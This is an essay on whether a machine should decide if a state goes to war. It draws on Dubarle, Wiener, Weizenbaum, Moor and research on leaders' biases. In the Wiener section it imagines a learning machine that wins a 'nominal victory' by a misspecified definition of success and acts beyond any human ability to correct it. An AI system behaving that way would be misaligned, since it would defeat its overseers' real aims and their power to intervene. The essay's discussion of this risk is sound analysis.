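# Letting an automated system decide whether a state goes to war

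## What it would mean for a machine to decide on war

The decision to go to war has always belonged to people, such as a monarch, a president, a cabinet or sometimes a parliament. Those people can be tired, frightened, badly informed or mainly interested in staying in office, and one proposed remedy is to give the decision to a computer. A state would supply it with national data, meaning figures that describe whole countries (population, industry, military spending, armed forces), for itself and its rivals. The computer would work out whether war is the right course, and supporters expect its answer to be free of human error and bias. Under full delegation, the complete version of this idea, the answer is binding, and the army moves or stays in barracks without anyone having to approve it.

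The decision at issue is the resort to force, a state's choice to start a war or a military attack. A separate body of law governs how a state fights once the war has begun. Most research on military AI is about that later stage, including weapons that select targets by themselves and software that suggests targets to officers. Erskine and Miller (2026) describe the decision to go to war as comparatively neglected in *Computer says, “war”?*, their introduction to a collection of research articles on AI and that decision.

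### The parts of a decision on war

A government considering war has to ask whether there is a threat or some other cause for fighting. It also has to ask what would happen if it fought and if it did not, and whether the likely result is worth the losses.

The legal scholars Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018), in *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, break these questions down further. The UN Charter lets a state use force in self-defence if an armed attack occurs, so a state that feels threatened needs to know how likely an attack is. A state that has already been attacked wants to know who did it, whether it needs force to respond, and how much force would be proportionate. For a state considering a first strike, they list three quantities: the damage it would suffer if it held back, the damage it would do if it struck and no attack had been coming, and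 the damage the enemy would do in return. Health planners routinely weigh false alarms against missed cases, but Deeks and colleagues doubt that political and military leaders weigh the risks this carefully before a war.

Much of this is prediction. Who carried out an attack is a question about the past, but as with a prediction, the answer depends on evidence and can turn out wrong. Whether the result is worth going to war for is a value judgement, and parts of the other questions are too, though less obviously. Someone has to decide how probable an attack must be before it counts as a threat, and how much a country should tolerate before force becomes necessary.

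An invented example shows how a decision on war can depend on the weight a government gives to foreign deaths, as well as on its forecasts. A government believes there is a 30 per cent chance that its neighbour will attack, and that the attack would kill 100,000 of its citizens. Waiting would therefore lead to 30,000 deaths on average, leaving aside the neighbour's own losses. Striking first would certainly end the danger, but it would kill 20,000 of the government's own people and 40,000 of the neighbour's. Striking leads to fewer deaths than waiting if the government counts only its own people (20,000 against 30,000), but more if it counts every death equally (60,000 against 30,000). The two options are equal when a foreign death counts for a quarter of a domestic one. Better data about the neighbour's army might change the 30 per cent estimate, but it could not settle which weight to use.

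A system that decides on war needs an objective, the quantity its designers want it to maximize, and the objective has to include a weight for each kind of gain and loss. Some of these weights will come from the choice of training data, without anyone writing them down as numbers. Deeks and colleagues expect a state that is deeply hesitant to use force to train its system on different historical examples from those a more willing state would choose. The two systems would then treat the same crisis differently.

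Goldfarb and Lindsay (2021) rely on much the same distinction in *Prediction and Judgment*, an article on AI in war. A Georgia Tech summary of their argument divides a decision into four parts: data about a situation, prediction, judgment and action. Judgment here means working out the best way to act in line with one's goals and values. Machine learning, in which software finds patterns in past data and applies them to new cases, has made prediction easier. Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that this makes good data and clear judgment more valuable, but warn that both may be lacking in war.

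### Predicting, recommending and deciding

A machine can have three roles in a state's decision to go to war. It can predict, for instance by putting the chance of an attack at 30 per cent. It can recommend an action. Deeks and colleagues imagine an algorithm that advises a state under attack to hit a certain command centre rather than a missile installation, because that would do most to stop the attack. Or it can decide, in which case its output triggers action without anyone's consent.

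Deeks and colleagues call informing a decision "far less radical" than making one, and they are plainly right about who holds the power. But a recommendation already contains an objective. A minister can accept a forecast and still argue about what to do. The recommendation "strike" combines a forecast with a judgment about how much each outcome matters, and the minister may be unable to tell which of the two produced it.

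Erskine and Miller see two routes by which existing technology could enter decisions on war. One is automated self-defence, in which a system detects an attack and responds with force without waiting for a human order. A government could take this route without ever explicitly handing over the decision to go to war, since it would only have to let a machine return fire. Their examples are automatic replies to cyber attacks and encounters between autonomous underwater or aerial vehicles, which could lead to unintended escalation (a move to a more violent or dangerous level of conflict).

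In the cyber version that Deeks and colleagues describe, the system would have to establish whether an incoming operation amounts to an armed attack, a lesser use of force or some other unlawful interference. It would then have to launch a reply of the matching kind, within the legal limits of necessity and proportionality, at a speed that may rule out human involvement, at least in part. Existing automatic defences such as the Phalanx, a gun that shoots down incoming missiles, mostly just ward off attacks. Deeks and colleagues warn that if two states both had systems that could counter-attack, they might enter an armed conflict without either of them immediately knowing it.

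The other route is the decision-support system, software that gives predictions or recommendations to the people who decide. It may replace some lower-level officials, but leaders still make the final decision.

Neither route is full delegation. Automated self-defence comes closer because nobody approves the shot, but the system decides only whether an attack is under way and how to respond, and people have already set the conditions under which it may fire. The machine in the original proposal would make the whole decision about going to war, including when nothing has yet provoked one.

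Specialists often describe the human role in such systems in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, a person must make or approve the decision before any action follows. A human on the loop watches a system that acts by itself and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the system runs without supervision once someone has set it up. Keeping a human in the loop is a weaker safeguard than it sounds because people tend to accept a computer's output without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias. Erskine and Miller fear that leaders could formally remain in the loop but do little more than endorse what the computer produces. They add that once advisory software is built into the systems commanders use to give orders, moving from advice to automatic escalation becomes technically feasible.

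Erskine and Miller call it "imminent and inevitable" that existing AI will have a more direct role in decisions about whether to resort to force. They point to the spread of such systems through courts, medicine and aviation, and to the fear that rivals will get ahead. They also cite the agreements that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each made in late 2024 to put their models to work for US defence and national security. Palantir, Anthropic's partner, promised that the models would help officials with their decisions. AI already contributes indirectly by helping to collect and analyse intelligence, and a consultancy and some contractors working with US special forces have reportedly tested software meant to predict an adversary's attacks.

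This is decent evidence that software will shape what leaders believe about a threat. It is much weaker evidence for anything beyond that, since none of these examples involves a government asking a machine whether to go to war, and Erskine and Miller grant that their forecast "remains speculative". They also find one clear exception to the trend, in that there is "very little inclination anywhere" to fully automate the decision to use nuclear weapons. Guaranteed retaliation could in principle strengthen deterrence, but several nuclear powers have promised to leave that decision to humans.

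### Dubarle's governing machine

The idea of a machine that takes on the entire question of whether to go to war goes back almost to the first computers. On 28 December 1948, *Le Monde* printed a review of *Cybernetics* by Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar and theologian with a strong interest in logic. In the book, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener had set out a new science of control and communication in animals and machines. Triclot (2010) points out in *La machine à gouverner*, a study of the article and its setting, that the book had been on sale for only about two months, and that there were then almost no machines in the world that we would now call computers, and none in France.

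The French text, which the technology critics Pièces et main d'œuvre reprinted in *Règne machinal* (2021), begins with the new calculating machines. One of them could calculate the path of a shell in thirty seconds, while a skilled person needed about two days. Dubarle then turned to a broader class of machines that gather information and turn it into knowledge or decisions. He suggested that one could imagine a machine that collected information on, say, production and markets, and worked out the likeliest developments from people's average psychology and the measures available at the time. One might even conceive of a state apparatus that covered the whole system of political decisions. Such a machine, he wrote, might make up, for good or ill, for the evident inadequacy of politicians and the usual machinery of politics.

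Dubarle argued that this was possible in theory. Human affairs only allow estimates of what is probable, so the machine would have to work with probabilities. Anti-aircraft predictors already did so when they estimated where a pilot who knew he was under fire would most likely be a moment later. A chess-playing machine would show that machines could also find the most favourable move, at least within certain limits. Dubarle also argued that government resembles the games in the mathematician John von Neumann's theory, where each player chooses a strategy on the assumption that the others are playing their best too, although government has many players, a great deal of data and incomplete rules.

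A state with such a machine would be the shrewdest player in every game, and the only one to coordinate all the separate decisions. (The English translation that Wiener printed in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1954) has "best-informed" instead of "shrewdest", a narrower claim.) The state could make every other player choose between almost immediate ruin and cooperation according to the plan, just by playing the game, with no outside violence.

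Dubarle was writing about government in general and did not work out the military case, which his argument fits less well. A state may be far shrewder than any of its citizens, but every state could build a machine, and they cannot all be the shrewdest. Claude Shannon of the Bell Telephone Laboratories addressed military use directly, suggesting that a chess machine might be a first step towards one that evaluates military situations and finds the best move. Wiener took the suggestion seriously, though he most feared the people who would use such machines to control others.

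Dubarle did not think the governing machine was close, and added that this was perhaps fortunate. One obstacle was the volume of information, but a more serious one was what he called the stability of prediction. Unlike the rules of chess, the rules of human affairs change over time, partly because the play creates new situations and partly because the players react to each result, sometimes very quickly. His example was the Gallup poll, which had wrongly forecast Harry Truman's defeat in the US presidential election a few weeks earlier. One failed poll is weak evidence, since a forecast can be wrong without anyone having reacted to it, but the general point does not depend on the example.

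Dubarle saw only two ways to make prediction stable. Either most players must be unaware enough for skilled players to exploit them, or they must be willing to leave the decisions to one or a few leaders with arbitrary privileges. He thought both led to a political Leviathan that made Hobbes's look like a pleasant joke. Both conditions are hard to imagine between hostile states, because an enemy government studies its opponent closely and has no wish to defer to it. Triclot recounts that by September 1950 Dubarle had grown more cautious, and wrote in the journal *Esprit* that the means for a scientifically effective government had hardly begun to exist.

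Fiction popularized both the idea of trusting machines with such decisions and doubts about it. In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), powerful computers run the world's economy so well that wars have become unnecessary. In his "The Machine That Won the War" (1961), the victors confess that they falsified the computer's data, altered its results and finally decided by tossing a coin.

### The positions and the points in dispute

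There are three main positions on who should decide whether a state goes to war. The first is that a machine should decide, and its decision should take effect. The second is that people should decide, because a choice of this kind belongs to them. The third is a compromise in which the machine advises and a leader decides.

Which of these is most convincing depends on four questions. Can anyone use the data that states have to compute how a war would end? Would the machine be impartial, judging the same facts in the same way, unswayed by emotion, personal interest or loyalty? How would other states behave towards a country that let a machine make this decision? And who may lawfully make the decision, and who must answer for it if it proves wrong?

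## The case for letting a machine decide

Full delegation has very few open advocates, and neither Dubarle nor Shannon called for it. One of the fairer statements of the case comes from an opponent, Renic (2026), who concedes in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom* that people have a "dismal historical record" of judging their chances in war. They have fought out of revenge, fear, love and frustration, whereas software would have no grievances and be under no pressure to agree with colleagues. Renic still thinks the hopes for AI here are largely misplaced. He also mentions a possible objection to his own worries, that AI is unlikely ever to be the main factor in whether a state starts a large war.

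The simplest form of the argument is that leaders misjudge wars in predictable ways, and that a machine would make better decisions because it would lack the causes of those misjudgements. Most of the evidence concerns the first claim.

### How leaders misjudge wars

States that start wars often lose them. Lindley and Schildkraut, in *Is War Rational*, counted the results of 79 large wars between states from 1815 to 1991 and found that the side that started the war won 55 per cent of the time. The figure fell from over 70 per cent before 1900 to 43 per cent for the 47 wars after that, and was 33 per cent for the 23 wars since 1945, but governments did not respond by starting fewer wars.

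Winning on the battlefield is also a low standard, since a state can defeat an enemy's army and still not get what it went to war for. In *Why Nations Still Fight*, Lebow (2025) recalls his earlier finding that in wars involving rising and great powers since 1648, the states that started the wars won only about half of them and achieved their political goals in only about a quarter. His newer data cover every significant use of force between states since 1945, and he finds miscalculation in nearly three-quarters of these cases, including Argentina's invasion of the Falklands, Iraq's occupation of Kuwait and Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

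These figures probably overstate how often leaders misjudge the odds. Lindley and Schildkraut assume that a state which starts a war and loses it must have miscalculated. But a government that attacked only when it had a 60 per cent chance of winning would lose four wars in ten without ever misjudging the odds. They reply that luck should not favour either side and cannot explain such a steep fall over time. That is a reasonable defence of the trend, but it does not show how many of the defeats were blunders. The trend is also open to dispute. Lindley and Schildkraut cite a study of great-power wars by Wang and Ray, which found that initiators won 52 to 56 per cent of the time in the three centuries after 1495, 74 per cent in the 19th century and 67 per cent in the 20th. Lebow uses case studies as well as results, which is a more direct way to find miscalculation, though hindsight makes it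 easier to see mistakes in a war that ended badly.

Experiments avoid this problem because researchers can record what people expect before anything happens. In 2006 Dominic Johnson, Rose McDermott and colleagues recruited people from around Cambridge, Massachusetts, for a war game in which each player ran a fictional country. Before it began, the players ranked themselves against the others. In each of six rounds they could negotiate, threaten, fight, surrender or do nothing, and they divided their country's wealth between the military, infrastructure and cash. The researchers paid them to take part and told them to expect a bonus for winning. *Hawkish Biases* (Kahneman and Renshon, 2009) reports that the players were generally too optimistic, and that those who made unprovoked attacks were especially likely to be overconfident.

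Paid volunteers in a game are in a very different position from heads of government, and the experiment cannot show that overconfidence made the players attack. But experience does not seem to reduce overconfidence much. Kahneman and Renshon cite another experiment in which professional financial analysts making predictions in their own field were as overconfident as students.

Overconfidence can lead both sides in a dispute to prefer fighting to a settlement that reflects their true chances of winning. Leaving aside draws, those chances add up to 100 per cent. If one government thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning and its enemy thinks it has a 60 per cent chance, the total is 130 per cent, so at least one of them is wrong. Kahneman and Renshon argue that wars generally occur when the two estimates add up to more than 100 per cent, apart from fairly rare cases in which a side expects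 to lose but fights for honour or ideology.

Kahneman, a psychologist who won the Nobel Prize in economics, and Renshon, a political scientist, consider biases beyond overconfidence. They imagine a leader with two advisers, a hawk who distrusts the enemy and favours force, and a dove who favours concessions. They review the known biases in human judgement and conclude that nearly all of them make the hawk more persuasive than he deserves to be.

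One of these biases affects how people explain what others do. In a 1967 experiment, Jones and Harris gave people essays for or against Fidel Castro. Even when readers knew the writers had been assigned a side, they largely assumed that the essays reflected the writers' real opinions. People make the same mistake about enemies. When they already dislike someone, they attribute hostile acts to character and friendly ones to pressure, so the hawk looks right whatever the enemy does. Students who had learned about this bias still made the mistake, which suggests that training leaders to avoid it might not help much.

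People also overestimate how obvious their own intentions are. During the Korean War, American forces advanced towards the Yalu River on the Chinese border. The US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, later wrote that the Chinese could have had no evidence that the advance threatened them. China had warned that it would intervene, and then sent almost 800,000 troops.

Several of the other biases make people more reluctant to give something up. In one experiment, people who had just received a coffee mug wanted $7.12 on average to part with it, while people choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.50. If two countries each agree to scrap a tenth of their weapons, each may give its own loss more weight than the other's, so an equal bargain looks unfair to both. People also take bigger risks to avoid a certain loss. Most people prefer a 90 per cent chance of losing $1,000 to a certain loss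 of $900, although the average loss is the same. A government losing a war faces a similar choice between accepting defeat and fighting on in the hope of avoiding it.

Kahneman and Renshon use the peace talks between Israel and Egypt in the 1970s to illustrate a mistake about probability. Israel had captured the Sinai Peninsula in 1967, and Israeli hawks argued against returning it because it would be valuable in another war. The relevant risk was the chance of war multiplied by the chance of losing it. Returning the Sinai might make Israel more likely to lose a war but make war itself less likely. Suppose, using invented figures, that keeping the Sinai meant a 40 per cent chance of war and a 20 per cent chance of losing that war, while returning it meant a 10 per cent chance of war and a 40 per cent chance of losing. The overall risk of defeat would be 8 per cent if Israel kept the Sinai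 and 4 per cent if it returned it. Someone who considered only what would happen once war had broken out would wrongly choose to keep it.

Most of Kahneman and Renshon's evidence comes from experiments unrelated to conflict, and they say that nobody can prove a bias caused a particular decision. They call the pattern "intriguing" and allow for exceptions. They point out that European politicians in the 1930s might have done better to blame Hitler's actions on his character and make fewer excuses for him. Lebow notes that errors can also prevent wars, when leaders are cautious because they overrate an enemy.

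A cabinet may not correct the errors of a single leader. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022), by Joshua Kertzer, Marcus Holmes, Brad LeVeck and Carly Wayne, reports three large experiments in which groups were just as prone to hawkish biases as individuals, whether they were hierarchies or groups of equals. In the Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022), Kertzer thought that Vladimir Putin might take greater military risks because the invasion of Ukraine had gone worse than he expected, and that group discussion was unlikely to prevent this.

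Advisers' own attitudes to the use of force may also shape what a state does. Kertzer and his co-authors argue this in a study of 2,881 discussions between US presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988 (described in Kertzer 2022). If they are right, the same crisis might end differently depending on which advisers took part in the discussions.

A leader may also start or continue a war because it is good for him, even if he knows it is bad for the country. Suppose that if a country makes peace now, it will lose one province and its president will lose his job. If it fights on, there is a 10 per cent chance of saving both, but otherwise the country will lose two provinces and the president will still lose his job. On average, the country loses more by fighting (1.8 provinces) than by making peace (one), but only fighting gives the president a chance of keeping his job. Kahneman and Renshon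 describe this problem in wars that are already going badly, and Lindley and Schildkraut mention leaders who start wars to distract people from troubles at home.

### What a machine would lack

A machine has no career to save and no pride in its own abilities. The South China Morning Post's *Artificial intelligence, immune to fear or favour, is helping to make China's foreign policy* (2018) makes this claim most directly. Feng Shuai, a researcher at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, told the newspaper that human beings "can never get rid of the interference of hormones or glucose". An AI policymaker, by contrast, would be immune to passion, honour, fear and other subjective factors.

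Some evidence supports the remark about hormones. *Testosterone and Aggression in a Simulated Crisis Game* (McDermott, Johnson and colleagues, 2007), a study of another crisis game, found that players with more testosterone tended to be more aggressive. Men have more testosterone and were also much more likely than women to act aggressively, so some of the link may reflect other differences between the sexes.

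Honour is probably more important. Lebow argues in *The Past and Future of War*, from his data on wars since 1648, that rising and leading powers have gone to war far more often for standing (their rank in the eyes of other states) than for security or material gain. A machine that gave no weight to standing would have no reason to fight many of these wars.

The argument is also quite good for some biases that do not involve strong feelings. A program written to calculate the risk of losing the Sinai by multiplying the two probabilities will do so every time. It will not value a territory more highly just because its state already owns it, unless someone has written that preference into its objective. The argument is less convincing for judgements about an enemy's intentions, because a system that learns from reports by suspicious officials may reproduce their suspicion.

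Feng added that the machine "would not even consider the moral factors that conflict with strategic goals". He seems to have meant that it would concentrate well on its task, but the same design has a drawback. Fear, shame and the prospect of losing office after a defeat sometimes stop people from starting wars. If a machine lacked these, its designers would have to build some other reason for restraint into its objective.

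The system in the newspaper's report did much less than Feng's description suggests. The foreign ministry's department of external security affairs was using an early version, built by the Chinese Academy of Sciences and called the geopolitical environment simulation and prediction platform. It estimated the risk of events such as political upheaval and terrorist attacks. A researcher at the academy said the ministry had used it to check "nearly all foreign investment projects" in recent years, with encouraging results. It could not make strategic decisions, although a version to support them was under construction.

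The researchers the newspaper quoted described the technology as decision support and stressed that people would make any final decision. One said the machine would never replace diplomats. The ministry confirmed only that it planned to use AI, so the details of what the system did come largely from people involved in the projects or familiar with them. The newspaper's report therefore gives no example of a government preparing to let a machine decide on war.

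*Искусственный интеллект и китайская дипломатическая стратегия* (Denisov, 2025), a Russian study of AI in Chinese diplomacy, describes the information on the ministry's use of such systems as very sparse and fragmentary. Feng has become more cautious. In 2019 he was still writing that AI could make strategic decisions a process of exact choice, with calculated probabilities and as little uncertainty as possible. By 2025 he and his co-authors were proposing "hybrid diplomacy", in which AI collects data and assesses risks while people build trust and negotiate. Denisov guesses that Feng changed his mind because the pandemic and Donald Trump's return to the White House had shown how badly algorithms cope with international crises.

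Denisov also cites another Chinese scholar, Shen Benqiu, who thinks that data analysis can make foreign policy more rational and help to keep politics out of it. Shen makes an exception for disputes over territory and trade, where he says data analysis cannot support decisions effectively. He does not explain why, but Denisov's explanation is that the two sides disagree about which evidence counts, so no algorithm can settle the matter objectively. If that is right, the method is weakest in territorial disputes, where a government might most want an impartial answer about whether to fight.

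### Would the machine's verdicts be better?

A machine free of fear and ambition could still make as many errors as people do. It has to be better at judging wars than the people it replaces, and its supporters need evidence from outside politics to show that it is.

Some of the most relevant evidence comes from psychology, where researchers since the 1950s have compared simple statistical rules with the judgement of trained experts on tasks such as diagnosing patients and predicting behaviour. The rules have generally done as well as the experts or better. This is partly because a rule combines a few facts in the same way every time, which requires no understanding, while an expert weighs them case by case and may give different answers to the same case on different days.

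A very crude rule might predict the outcomes of wars better than the leaders who start them. Kahneman and Renshon mention a study of people who had started small businesses, who typically put their chance of success at 80 per cent or more when the real figure was about a third. Initiators of wars have also won roughly a third of the time since 1945. A standard way to score such forecasts is to square the gap between the stated probability and the result (1 for a win, 0 for anything else) and average over all the cases, so a lower score is better. If leaders who start wars were as confident as these entrepreneurs and put their chance of victory at 80 per cent, they would score 0.44. A rule that always put it at one in three would score 0.22.

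This shows how much a forecaster can gain just by being less confident. It does not show that the rule could choose which wars to fight, because the rule uses no information about the countries involved and would give the same answer for every war, including the third that succeed. To choose between wars, a machine would need to find the features that separate likely victories from likely defeats.

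The psychologists' tasks are much better suited to this than war is. A hospital may see thousands of similar patients and find out within months what was wrong with them. Lindley and Schildkraut's list contains 79 wars in 176 years, only 23 of them after 1945. Even if those 23 were a random sample of modern wars, the estimate that initiators win a third of the time would have a margin of error of nearly 20 percentage points. With so few cases, it would be hard to learn much about how weapons, geography, allies and morale combine to affect the result.

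The results of wars can also take a long time to become clear. Kahneman and Renshon judge the return of the Sinai by the decades of peace that followed. Renic gives the example of the 2011 intervention in Libya, where a coalition of NATO states was always going to beat Muammar Gaddafi's forces. A system that predicted a quick victory would have been right, but the country later collapsed. Someone has to decide whether to record Libya as a success before a machine can learn from it. Renic thinks that what counts as success varies so much between wars, and even within one war, that comparisons may be useless. Cases where a government decided against war have no result to record, because nobody finds out how the war would have gone.

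One reply from supporters is that a machine can practise through simulation. The South China Morning Post described systems that learned board games by playing against themselves, and Liu Yu, who had helped to develop a war game system for the Chinese military, said that AI could think many more steps ahead than a person. Simulation can provide as many cases as anyone wants. But people write its rules, so a machine may become very good at winning wars that fit its designers' assumptions and not real ones. Dubarle had already observed that the rules of human affairs, unlike those of chess, change during play.

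The better reply is that leaders have the same problem. Few heads of government start more than one or two wars, and they often leave office before the full results are known. If 79 wars are too few for a machine to learn from, a leader can hardly have learned much from one or two. The machine only has to decide better than the leader, and where neither can predict much, its steadiness and lower confidence might be enough. I say only "might" because the evidence from psychology comes from tasks with far more cases, and the example with the entrepreneurs depends on a guess about how confident leaders are.

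Better forecasts might also leave a state no better off. *Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, 2011) uses a computer model of competing actors to argue that overconfidence in war can be an advantage. It can increase ambition and resolve, help a state bluff opponents, and bring net gains from risky opportunities despite some failures. A state with a perfectly realistic machine might fight fewer foolish wars but give way more often to reckless neighbours.

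All this could support a machine that only gives advice. The argument for making its verdict binding comes from Lebow's conclusion that leaders who miscalculate usually do not lack information, but ignore it because they want to believe that force will work. A leader who ignores his intelligence service can also ignore a computer, and he is most likely to do so when he is most determined to fight. If ignoring information is the main cause of bad wars, better advice will not prevent many of them, and the machine must be able to overrule the leader.

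This is probably the best argument for letting a machine decide rather than just advise, but Lebow's work also raises a problem for it. He thinks reformers concentrate too much on decision-making procedures and should examine the assumptions policymakers start with, which are often unspoken and sometimes dangerous. A machine would replace the procedure, but the people who choose its data and objective could still build the same assumptions into it, where they might be harder to notice.

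### Wars that leaders choose deliberately

The main objection to this argument is that many wars are not mistakes. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita wrote in 1981 that planning a war is "a rational process consisting of careful and deliberate calculations". Richard Betts, another political scientist, holds that states go to war because they want things they consider worth a war. On this view, most of the reasons for fighting would remain even if a machine removed every bias.

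In 1973, for example, Egypt attacked Israel even though many historians think President Anwar Sadat knew he could not win militarily. He hoped that a limited war would create enough international pressure to get back the territory Egypt had lost in 1967. A machine's prediction of military defeat would have added nothing to what he knew, and a machine that took his political aim into account might have recommended the attack. Lindley and Schildkraut reply that Sadat would have preferred to win, and that victory usually serves a leader's aims better than defeat. That is true, but he had to choose between a war he would probably lose and leaving the territory under Israeli control.

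A better reply is that a war can be both deliberate and mistaken, because a government may know what it wants and still be wrong about whether force will achieve it. Lebow's figures cover political goals as well as military victory. If initiators achieve their political goals in only about a quarter of their wars, many deliberate choices must have rested on poor odds, poor judgement or both. Wars that serve the leader but harm the country are also deliberate, and delegation is meant to prevent those too. The machine would have no political office to protect, so it could decide against a war that was useful only to the president.

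A machine's lack of bias would not prevent wars in which a government wants something, judges its chances correctly and accepts the losses. If the machine has the same objective as the government, it will recommend the same war. If its objective gives less weight to territory or standing, or more to foreign lives, it may recommend against the war, but that would be because of its designers' values.

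A supporter could answer that a country should fix these values in peacetime, before any leader is trying to avoid defeat or save an election. People might well choose more sensible values then than they would in a crisis. The arrangement would work only if leaders could not change the values later. The researchers in the South China Morning Post's report acknowledged, as a weakness of their own systems, that an operator can affect the results by altering some of the parameters. A president who is determined to go to war and controls the people who run the machine could do the same.

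## The case for keeping the decision with people

Even if no president tampered with the machine, it might pursue something its makers never wanted. Norbert Wiener, who worked on the mathematics of anti-aircraft fire during the Second World War and refused military work afterwards, made this argument in the 1960s. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum later argued that people should keep some decisions even if computers could get them right. Renic argues that nobody can estimate the chance of success in a war without first defining success, which he considers a moral and political question.

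### The wrong victory

When Wiener replied to Dubarle, he feared the machine's owners more than the machine. In the first edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he described the book partly as a warning against the "purely selfish exploitation" of what machines could do. By 1960 computers had begun to learn, and he also worried about the machines themselves.

The main example in Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) was a checkers program that Arthur Samuel had written at IBM. The program scored each move by adding up weighted features, such as pieces gained or lost and freedom of movement. From time to time it stopped playing, reviewed past games and changed the weights so that they fitted the won games better than the lost ones. After 10 to 20 hours, such a program could beat the person who had written it. People had supplied the features and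 the definition of winning, and the program had learned to win by adjusting the weights.

Norbert Wiener thought it quite possible that governments would use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The machines could not learn from real nuclear wars, because humanity would probably be gone before there had been enough of them, and the weapons would have changed in the meantime. The designers would have to use war games, and someone would have to define victory. Defining victory is safe in checkers because the players want only to win under the rules. If the definition used in the war games differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing everything the country cared about, including its survival.

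A machine that has learned to win a war game will pursue victory even if its own side is exterminated, unless the definition of victory rules this out. It would be working as its makers had built it. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener compares such a machine to the magic in W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw". A man uses a magic paw to wish for £200. Soon afterwards, a visitor from the factory where his son works tells him that his son has died in an accident and that the company is offering £200 in sympathy. The man had not said that he wanted the money only if his son lived.

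Wiener's most alarming example is also one of the easiest to fix, because any sensible designer would remember to rule it out. Other omissions are harder to spot. If a war game gives points for damage to the enemy and none for peace, training on it will reward a machine for attacking in almost any crisis. Designers could easily miss this if they had built the game to teach officers how to fight, because the question of whether to fight would never have come up.

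Wiener expected such omissions because people rarely state a purpose completely in advance. Normally they do not need to, since they can watch what happens and correct themselves. He said he would hate to ride in an automatic car on its first trial unless it had a handle that let him take over before it hit a tree. If a machine acts too fast for anyone to correct it, its designers have to foresee every step. Fail-safe devices are useful but do not solve this problem, because engineers can only build them against dangers they have already recognised.

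He also thought that the people who wrote the rules might have reasons to leave things out. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, so every estimate of the hunger and disease that would follow was a guess. Low guesses looked patriotic and suited generals, admirals and missile companies, who would lose much of their purpose if everyone agreed that a nuclear war would destroy the country that started it.

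How well this argument applies to starting a war depends on how much time passes between the decision and the attack. It applies fully to an automatic nuclear strike. An invasion can take weeks to prepare, so people would probably see what the machine's decision was leading to before any soldier crossed a border. Under full delegation, however, they would have no power to stop it, and if they did, the machine's decision would not be binding.

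The philosopher James Moor argued in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979) that people do not always need the power to override a computer. He imagines computers that drive much more safely than people do, and an accident rate that soars whenever passengers take over. He thinks this would be a persuasive argument for not letting them take over. His reasoning resembles the argument that a machine must be able to overrule a leader who is determined to fight. But the car example depends on a long record showing that the computer is safer and on agreement about what an accident is, neither of which exists for decisions on war.

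### Compassion and judgement

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum wrote that computers should never make important decisions, because they would always lack compassion and wisdom. He thought this even though he accepted that artificial intelligence might be possible. He had written ELIZA, an early conversational program, and had seen how readily people credited it with human qualities.

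The case for keeping this decision with people rests on a distinction between deciding and choosing, which Just Tech explains in its short summary of the book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. Deciding is a computation that someone could eventually program, while choosing requires judgement, which can include non-mathematical things such as emotions. On this account, a computer might decide which of two plans of attack would lose fewer soldiers, but whether to attack at all would be a choice.

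Weizenbaum's examples included the work of judges and psychiatrists. In a passage Moor quotes, Weizenbaum allows that computers might sometimes reach correct decisions in such work, but only "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". *What computers shouldn't do*, a set of University of St Andrews lecture slides on his book, adds battlefield planning to the list. If a computer should not plan a battle, it presumably should not start the war either. The slides also give another of his reasons, which is that large AI programs are incomprehensible. Their example is the chess computer Deep Blue. A person may know how it works without knowing why it made a particular move against Garry Kasparov.

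He also worried that calculation could crowd out moral argument. Another set of slides, the University of St Andrews' *Computer Power and Human Reason*, retells his story about scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam. They thought a moral objection would not be enough, so they suggested using landmines widely instead. They began by asking whether the United States should be bombing Vietnam this way and ended up helping it do something similar by other means. The story does not depend on computers. In a passage quoted in *The Limits of Computation*, Weizenbaum writes that computers had merely strengthened an existing pressure towards a more rationalistic view of society.

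Moor disagreed that computers must always be outsiders to human concerns and therefore bad judges of them. He thought Weizenbaum had confused a lack of information with a lack of competence. A doctor from abroad may make better medical decisions than anyone in the community she visits, and a computer that has never had an infection may be good at deciding how to treat one.

Moor thought the way to find out whether a computer is competent is to test it. Its record is enough when everyone can see which decisions were right, as in betting on horses, but people also have to examine its reasons when they disagree about what is right, as in marking essays. His example was MYCIN, a program that used more than 200 rules to advise doctors on antibiotics and could explain how it had reached its conclusions. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found 75 per cent of its recommendations acceptable.

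Testing a computer is a good answer to the claim that it could never be competent, but a machine that decides on war would struggle to pass the test. With so few wars on record, a government would have to judge the machine by its reasons. Specialists in infection largely agree on what makes a good reason for giving a drug, but historians and politicians still argue about whether wars of a century ago were justified.

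MYCIN's explanations also described the rules that had produced its advice. Another system might write a persuasive case for war that had little to do with how it reached its verdict, and a cabinet might not be able to tell. Moor himself thought that "the computer says so" should carry no weight until someone had rigorously tested the computer's competence. He considered this especially important where computers had a part in decisions to launch missiles.

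### What counts as success

Renic writes within the just war tradition, a long debate about when war is morally acceptable and how people may fight it. One of its principles, dating from the sixteenth century, is that nobody should go to war without a "reasonable prospect of success". War ruins so many innocent lives that even a good cause does not usually justify a hopeless war. This principle seems better suited to a computer than most of the tradition's others, because a prospect of success sounds like a probability.

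However, people have to define success before they can estimate its probability. For Ukraine, success could mean retaking Crimea, recovering all the territory Russia has seized since 2022, or surviving as an independent state. A machine could give a different figure for each, but the Ukrainian government would still have to say which one it was fighting for. Renic cites the political theorist Cian O'Driscoll, who complains that the principle usually rests on an unexamined idea of success. Renic fears that AI would make this worse by encouraging leaders to treat war as an engineering problem.

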